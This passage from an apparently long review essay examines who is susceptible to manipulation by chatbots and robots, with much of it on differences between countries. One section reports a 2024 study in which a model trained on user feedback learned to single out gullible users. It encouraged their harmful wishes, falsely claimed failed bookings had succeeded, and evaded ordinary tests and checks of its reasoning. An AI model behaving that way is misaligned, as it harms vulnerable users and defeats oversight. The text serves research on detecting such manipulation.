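| Using AI recommendations often | 0.39 |
| Critical attitude to marketing | −0.36 |
| Awareness of how algorithms work | −0.44 |

Trust had the strongest connection, but even trust accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the susceptibility ratings (0.47 squared).

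The main problem is that the survey measured how easily people think they are manipulated. It would rank a shopper who notices every countdown timer and admits that they sometimes work on her as more vulnerable than one who gives in to twice as many but believes that she chose freely. People who consider themselves hard to fool may also claim to understand algorithms, which would produce the negative correlation even if understanding algorithms protected nobody.

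Maciaszczyk and Kocot acknowledge that self-reports can mislead and that their correlations don't establish causes. They also don't report which country the shoppers lived in or how they recruited them, and they assume their scales are reliable because each attitude had several questions. *Analysis of Dark AI Patterns Manipulation Vulnerability Levels in the E-Commerce Environment* (Maciaszczyk, Kocot and colleagues, 2026), also based on a 2025 survey of 429 people, describes susceptibility as "moderate and relatively uniform". But the average in Maciaszczyk and Kocot's paper was 3.00, the midpoint of the scale, which many people also choose when they don't know.

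None of these studies tested directly whether people who feel able to spot manipulation can do so, but the bookshop experiment offers a clue. In it, 22.3% of the persuasive chatbot's customers reported bias, compared with 11.7% of search users. If a customer is equally likely to have used either system, reporting bias raises the probability that she used the persuasive chatbot from 50% to about 66%, while reporting none lowers it only to about 47%. A customer's sense that something is wrong is therefore worth taking seriously, but failing to notice bias is very little evidence that she wasn't talking to the persuasive chatbot.

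Technical knowledge may not protect users from believing a chatbot's flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users correctly explained that training on human ratings can make chatbots flatter people, while others blamed a business decision or the users themselves. Someone who knows the correct explanation can still believe a chatbot that praises her business plan. The Bayreuth experiment on investment advice suggests that expertise in the subject isn't a reliable defence either.

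The evidence on personality is even weaker. Of the two highly attached residents in van Maris and colleagues' study, one tended to form secure attachments to people and the other fearful ones, but two people are too few to establish a pattern. There may be no general trait of being easy to manipulate. Helberger and colleagues note that one person may respond more to hearing what her friends did and another to a prominent button, so a profile of each customer is valuable to a firm.

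### Models that single out susceptible users

A firm may not need to build such profiles deliberately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to earn approval from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. A company might train a chatbot on "thumbs up" ratings in much the same way.

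| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user's enjoyment after making the choice | Leave out the drawbacks |
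| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. To make the therapy-like conversations more realistic, the researchers then limited this to a minority of users, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the researchers didn't tell the model that these users were gullible.

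The people most at risk from training on user feedback are those who approve of what harms them. When a user is grateful for bad advice, training reinforces it, whereas an angry user would press "thumbs down" and training would steer the model away from such advice.

Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem when 2% of users were susceptible, because the model scored no worse than before training. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so someone checking that reasoning for bad intentions might also have found nothing. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations often worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began discouraging people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

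The experiment dates from November 2024 and involved no real users. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour emerge in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are small compared with the leading chatbots of 2026. Later work shows that chatbots can behave very differently depending on the user, as Grok did in the mental health audit. That fits the pattern Williams and colleagues found, but it isn't evidence that a commercial chatbot has learned to look for gullible people, because a chatbot that mirrors a user's mood would also treat someone with mania differently from someone calm.

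The result nevertheless suggests that audits can miss manipulation aimed only at certain users. The scripted users in De Freitas's audit had no shared history with the companion apps. If an app had learned to plead only with users who seemed dependent on it, the audit would have missed those pleas. To detect them, an auditor would have to simulate dependent users as well.

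## Does susceptibility differ between countries, and is culture the reason?

Firms sell the same chatbots and robots in dozens of countries, and users in some of them may be easier to mislead. Many researchers expect national culture to matter, and some expect Japanese users to be unusually open to humanlike machines. Studies often find differences between countries, but it is much harder to show that these are differences in susceptibility, or that culture causes them.

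Suppose a shop's chatbot promotes an overpriced kettle in two countries. In the first, 10% of customers buy it from an ordinary list and 30% buy it after talking to the chatbot. In the second, 40% buy it from the list and 50% after talking to the chatbot. Customers in the second country buy the kettle more often either way, perhaps because they drink more tea. But the chatbot raised purchases by 20 percentage points in the first country and only 10 in the second, so customers in the first country are more susceptible to it. To show this, researchers need a control group in each country, and they have to compare how much the chatbot increased purchases rather than how many customers bought the kettle after talking to it.

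### How humanlike a chatbot seems in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people. The first covered ten countries, with 200 people in the US and 100 in each of the others. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, on everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was an AI. They then rated how humanlike it was, from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike), and the countries' ratings fell into two clusters.

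| Countries | People | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Brazil | 600 | 3.98 |
| United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea | 500 | 3.29 |

The researchers formed the clusters after seeing the ratings, and sorting any ten countries into high and low scorers will produce a gap. But with samples of this size, sorting alone would produce a gap of only about 0.2 points, so most of the 0.69-point gap needs another explanation.

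The averages are a poor guide to any one person's rating, because cluster membership accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Ratings also varied with age, rising until roughly the late forties and then falling. Age doesn't explain why ratings were higher in Nigeria and Egypt than in Japan and Germany, because Nigerians and Egyptians are younger on average, which should have lowered their ratings.

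Nobody tried to sell these participants anything or change their minds. An Indonesian user who finds a chatbot humanlike may be no more likely to follow its advice than a German user who finds it mechanical.

### Does a more humanlike chatbot win more trust?

The second experiment tested part of that link. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries (the US, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil) and made the chatbot more humanlike in two ways. They changed its style by giving it a human emoji and a name such as Alex, having it write informally, and varying the speed and length of its replies. They also made it more sociable by adding warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Each participant chatted with a version that had both changes, only one, or neither.

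Having both features raised the average humanlike rating by 0.39 points. The increase was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the US but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the abstract says that humanlike design reliably increased anthropomorphism "across all sampled countries".

The increase was significant in three of the six countries, but this doesn't show that the design fails in the other three. Each country had only about 100 people per version. If the true increase were 0.39 points everywhere, samples of that size would give a significant result about 63% of the time, or in about four countries out of six. Three significant results are therefore compatible with no difference between countries.

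Participants also played a trust game, in which each could send the chatbot some of 100 points that were worth real money, in the hope of getting more back. People sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike. Further tests ruled out all but a small difference, which is fairly good evidence that the design had no important effect on trust in the game. People did send the humanlike version more messages, though it also wrote more to them.

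The game may be a poor model of trusting a chatbot's advice, because the researchers told participants that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, a warning that shops and companion apps seldom give. However, the design didn't significantly increase trust in the questionnaires either. It also left ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence unchanged, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people won't trust a friendlier machine more unless they also think it more capable.

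### Brazil and Japan

People in Brazil and Japan seemed to react in opposite ways to humanlike AI design. In Brazil, it made people more eager to use the AI again, more engaged, more inclined to see it as a friend and more trusting. In Japan, the version with a humanlike style but no added warmth made people less eager to use it again, less inclined to see it as a friend and less trusting.

This is the study's most striking result, but it should be treated with caution. The study compared six outcomes across three versions of the chatbot and six countries, for a total of 108 tests. Even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would be significant by chance. The Brazilian results are more convincing than one isolated result would be because several of them are in the same direction, though someone who enjoyed the chat would probably give higher answers to all these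 questions. The trust results in both countries are based on self-reports, not on the points participants sent.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say that they don't support definitive conclusions about individual countries. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they call the effects "culturally contingent". Because of an upload problem, they also hadn't formally registered their plan for this experiment before collecting the data, so readers can't verify which tests they intended to run.

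### The UK, the US and India

Google DeepMind's experiments on policy, money and health come closer to measuring susceptibility, because the chatbot tried to change people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues compared the three countries on four outcomes for each topic, or 12 comparisons for each pair of countries.

| Pair | Significant differences | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| India and the US | 12 | 0 |
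| India and the UK | 10 | 2 |
| The UK and the US | 5 | 7 |

(The paper's text says that 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US were not significant. Its own table lists 12, of which 7 were not.)

In both the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, such as asking to consult a health adviser or giving up part of their bonus, but their beliefs strengthened less often. Americans were more likely than British participants to strengthen their beliefs about policy and to donate.

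These results don't show that the chatbot had a stronger effect in one country than in another. For these tests, Akbulut and colleagues combined all the participants in each country, including the third or so who had only read the cards. Indian participants may be more willing to sign petitions and see advisers, with or without the chatbot. The mismatch between their beliefs and their actions makes this more plausible, since a chatbot that had persuaded them should have changed both.

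For the missing calculation, researchers would subtract the result for the cards from the result for the chatbot in each country, then compare those differences between countries. Even over 10,000 participants may be too few for a precise comparison. For petitions, a comparison of India and the UK could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 12 percentage points between the two countries' effects, which is twice the chatbot's average effect on petitions across all three countries.

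The tasks also differed.

| | UK | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Tax on private schools, high-speed rail, facial recognition | Public broadcasting, work requirements for public health insurance, facial recognition | Farm subsidies, a national minimum wage, the rights of gig workers |
| Safe fund, good and bad year | +8% and −2% | +8% and −2% | +12% and −5% |
| Risky fund, good and bad year | +25% and −25% | +25% and −25% | +30% and −30% |
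| Bonus that people could donate from | £3 | $3 | ₹180 |

These adaptations made the tasks realistic, since few people in Delhi have a view on British rail, but they also made the results harder to compare. More people may want to sign a petition about wages than one about trains, whichever side they take. The British bonus was worth more than the American one, which might partly explain why British participants donated less often. ₹180 is worth about $2 at the exchange rate, but it buys much more in India than $2 does in the US. The Indian stake in the investment task is ₹180 in the paper's main text but ₹60 in the instructions for participants.

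### Earlier experiments with robots

Researchers compared countries long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots, several of which measured whether people took a robot's advice.

Two of the studies dealt with Chinese users and whether a robot's advice was explicit ("Put the torch first") or implicit ("A torch can be handy at night"). Rau and colleagues tested 16 Chinese and 16 German participants. The Chinese group found the robots more likeable and trustworthy, and was more willing to accept implicit advice. In *When in Rome*, Wang, Rau and colleagues (2010) had 320 Chinese and American participants make decisions with a robot. Chinese participants changed their decisions more when the robot was implicit, and Americans when it was explicit. But the Chinese participants also had a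 more negative attitude to robots and relied less on the advice.

Chinese users were more receptive than Germans in one experiment and less receptive than Americans in the other. These results can't be used to rank the three nationalities, because the robots and tasks were different. The finding about style looks more useful. If people follow advice more readily when it comes in a familiar form, a firm that adapts its chatbot to each market may gain influence in all of them.

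*Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (Andrist, Ziadee and colleagues, 2015) supports the same conclusion. The researchers compared Arabic-speaking robots in Lebanon with English-speaking robots in the US, using 96 participants. The robots differed in how much practical knowledge and rhetorical skill they showed. Rhetorical skill increased a robot's credibility more in Arabic than in English. According to Lim and colleagues, Arab participants were also more likely than Americans to follow the recommendations of a rhetorically skilled robot, and less likely to follow those of a knowledgeable robot with little rhetoric.

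Everyone in Lebanon heard Arabic and everyone in the US heard English, so the effect of culture can't be separated from that of language. Language can change the results even within one country. In a second experiment, with 32 people, the robot's knowledge and rhetoric had more effect when it spoke the local dialect than when it spoke formal Arabic.

### Individualism and collectivism

Researchers on robots and culture most often use the theory of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared the values of employees in different countries. He described national cultures along several dimensions, including power distance, which is how far people accept inequalities in power. The best known dimension runs from individualism to collectivism. People in individualist cultures tend to value independence and speak directly, while those in collectivist cultures tend to define themselves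 through their relationships and leave more unsaid. Researchers usually treat the US as the typical individualist country and Japan as a typical collectivist one.

The theory fits the findings on communication fairly well, since Chinese participants responded better to implicit advice and Americans to explicit advice. It fits poorly with the findings on how humanlike a chatbot seems. If collectivism were the reason, Japan and South Korea should resemble Indonesia more than the US, but both clustered with the US.

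*The influence of culture on consumer perceptions of deceptiveness* applied the theory to deception, though not deception by machines. In an online survey, 400 Chinese and 400 Canadian consumers rated how deceptive four cases of insurance fraud were. The Canadians, whose culture is more individualist, rated them as more deceptive. Cultural tightness, meaning how strictly a society enforces its norms, was also associated with higher ratings.

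But the survey also measured each person's own values, and people who accepted hierarchy and differences in status tended to see less deception, whether they were individualists or collectivists. If individualism itself made people more alert to deception, individualists of every kind should have given higher ratings. Canada and China also differ in many other ways, such as how people buy insurance and how far they trust insurers. Finally, people who condemn a fraud in a survey may still fall for one.

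This is a general problem with using a country's average to explain what its people do, because a woman in Osaka may be more individualist than a woman in Ohio. Lapomarda and colleagues propose a sensible way to avoid it, which is to measure each participant's values with a questionnaire and relate them to how that participant sees robots. They have not yet tested this approach.

Countries also contain more than one culture, so a national average can hide differences between groups. Lim and colleagues describe an experiment in Qatar in which Arabic speakers preferred a robot that apologised for not knowing an answer, and felt closer to it than English speakers did.

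### Distance from the United States

Cultural distance replaces Hofstede's dimensions with a single number. Researchers calculate it by comparing how people in two countries answer a large set of questions about values and beliefs. It is close to zero if both populations give a similar mix of answers, and grows as the mixes diverge.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people in countries further from the US tended to rate the chatbot as more humanlike. The correlation was 0.52, but it was not significant (p = 0.127). The analysis included only ten countries, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. The data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.16 (weak and in the opposite direction) to 0.87 (very strong).

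Even a significant correlation would not establish the cause. The four countries in the lower cluster are all rich, and the six in the higher cluster are all poorer. Income could affect how humanlike a chatbot seems for reasons that have little to do with values, for example through people's schooling or the other machines and services they can compare the chatbot with.

### Are Japanese users more open to humanlike machines?

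The usual argument starts from religion. In Japanese animism and Buddhism, things as well as living beings may have souls, so a robot with feelings should seem less strange in Japan than in countries where Christianity drew a sharper line between people and objects. Lim and colleagues add that Japanese comics and films often show robots as kind and just, whereas Western ones also include many killer robots.

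Some results are consistent with a difference between countries. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, asked people in Japan and the US about a robot that must decide whether to sacrifice one miner to save four. On ten-point scales, Japanese participants trusted the robot more (6.5 against 6.0) and were more willing to say that robots can feel fear, pain and joy (3.5 against 2.2). However, 3.5 is on the "disagree" side of the scale, so the average Japanese participant doubted that robots feel anything. The samples also differed in age and occupation. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, and the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37.

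Japanese people may also treat machines more considerately. LMU Munich's *Philosophy* (2025) describes games in which players could cooperate with a partner or exploit it. People in the US and Europe exploited cooperative machines significantly more often than people in Japan. The researchers suggest that Westerners feel guilty about exploiting a person but not a machine, while Japanese players feel equally guilty about both. If so, a companion app that begs users to stay might work better in Japan. Researchers haven't tested this in the experiments on farewells, the first of which included only US adults.

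Other results go against the claim. Lim and colleagues report a comparison of 467 people from seven nationalities, in which Americans had the most favourable attitudes to robots. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, were more positive than non-owners wherever they lived. Japanese participants in the ten-country study found the chatbot less humanlike than Indians or Brazilians did, and they seemed to like it less when its style became more humanlike.

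Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are used to humanlike machines expect more of them and notice when they seem false. That may be why the Japanese participants didn't like the humanlike chatbot, but the result is weak evidence for a cultural explanation, because animism could have explained the opposite result. The participants' comments also give little support to animism as an explanation. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about a third of all participants mentioned how the conversation flowed, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned a soul.

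Most of the evidence cited to show that Japanese users are easier to deceive or manipulate is about how people treat machines. It doesn't support that conclusion, because a person can feel considerate towards a robot and still ignore its advice.

### What else could cause the differences?

People in different countries may use rating scales differently, with some readily choosing "completely humanlike" and others avoiding the ends of any scale. This could account for part of the gap between the two clusters. It could also hide an experiment's effect, because people who already give a plain chatbot a high score have little room to raise it. That may be why humanlike design had no clear effect in Egypt and India. However, ratings in Brazil also started high, and humanlike design did have a clear effect there.

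The samples may not represent their countries. The ten-country study recruited from a commercial survey panel, so it included only people who were online and willing to answer questionnaires. Indians took part in Hindi, the first language of fewer than half the population. The researchers then excluded 481 respondents from the first experiment and 1,212 from the second (a third of its participants), mostly for failing attention checks. If more people failed in some countries than in others, those who remained were not equally typical of their countries. The study had no Chinese sample because the chatbot's software was unavailable in China.

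Language also complicates comparisons between countries. Researchers often check a translation by having a second translator put it back into the original language and looking for changes, as Komatsu and colleagues did. This works for a fixed story, but a chatbot writes something new each time. GPT-4o received its instructions in English everywhere and replied in the user's language. The same instruction to be casual might produce charming Portuguese and rude Japanese, so Brazilian and Japanese users would react in opposite ways even if they felt the same about machines. The researchers did have experts check that the versions were consistent across languages. Politeness norms are also part of culture, but if the chatbot's tone caused the difference, a better script would remove it, and describing one nation as more trusting than another would be misleading.

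Experience with the technology could also explain differences between countries. Lim and colleagues describe a comparison of 69 French and Japanese participants in which those with longer exposure to robots had more positive attitudes, whatever their nationality. Koreans, however, are familiar with robots but do not always like them more. The evidence is weaker still for chatbots, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant link between people's earlier use of AI and how humanlike they found their chatbot.

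### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would offer people in every country the same choice between products, one of which is clearly worse. Some would talk to a chatbot with a hidden goal of selling the worse product, and others to an honest chatbot with the same facts. Researchers would count how many people choose the worse product, so answering styles would matter much less. The products would be fictitious so that they are equally unfamiliar everywhere, and the money at stake would equal, say, an hour's local wage.

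In countries where many people are bilingual, researchers would randomly assign the language each participant uses. All participants would fill in a questionnaire about their values before the chat and rate the same translated transcript after it. The results would then differ depending on the cause.

| Possible cause | What the researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Answering styles | Countries differ in how they rate the identical transcript, but not in how far the chatbot changes choices |
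| Unrepresentative samples | Differences shrink when the researchers compare people of similar age, education and income |
| Language or the chatbot's fluency | Bilingual people react differently depending on the language they were given |
| Experience with AI | Differences shrink among people who have used chatbots equally often |
| Personal values | A person's values predict how much the chatbot changes her choice, even among people from the same country |

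If the chatbot's effect still differed between countries after all these checks, and personal values accounted for the difference, there would be a good case that culture was the reason. If values didn't account for it, the cause might be something else that people in a country share, such as its consumer laws or how often they encounter online fraud.

To detect a difference of 10 percentage points between the chatbot's effects in two countries, the experiment would need about 750 people in each of four groups, or 3,000 in total. But comparing two countries would not show whether culture was the reason, since they differ in too many other ways. If the true correlation between the chatbot's effect and cultural distance were 0.52, a study would need about 27 countries for an 80% chance of detecting it. These should include rich countries whose values differ greatly from those of the US and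 poorer countries whose values are similar, so that the effects of income and culture can be told apart.
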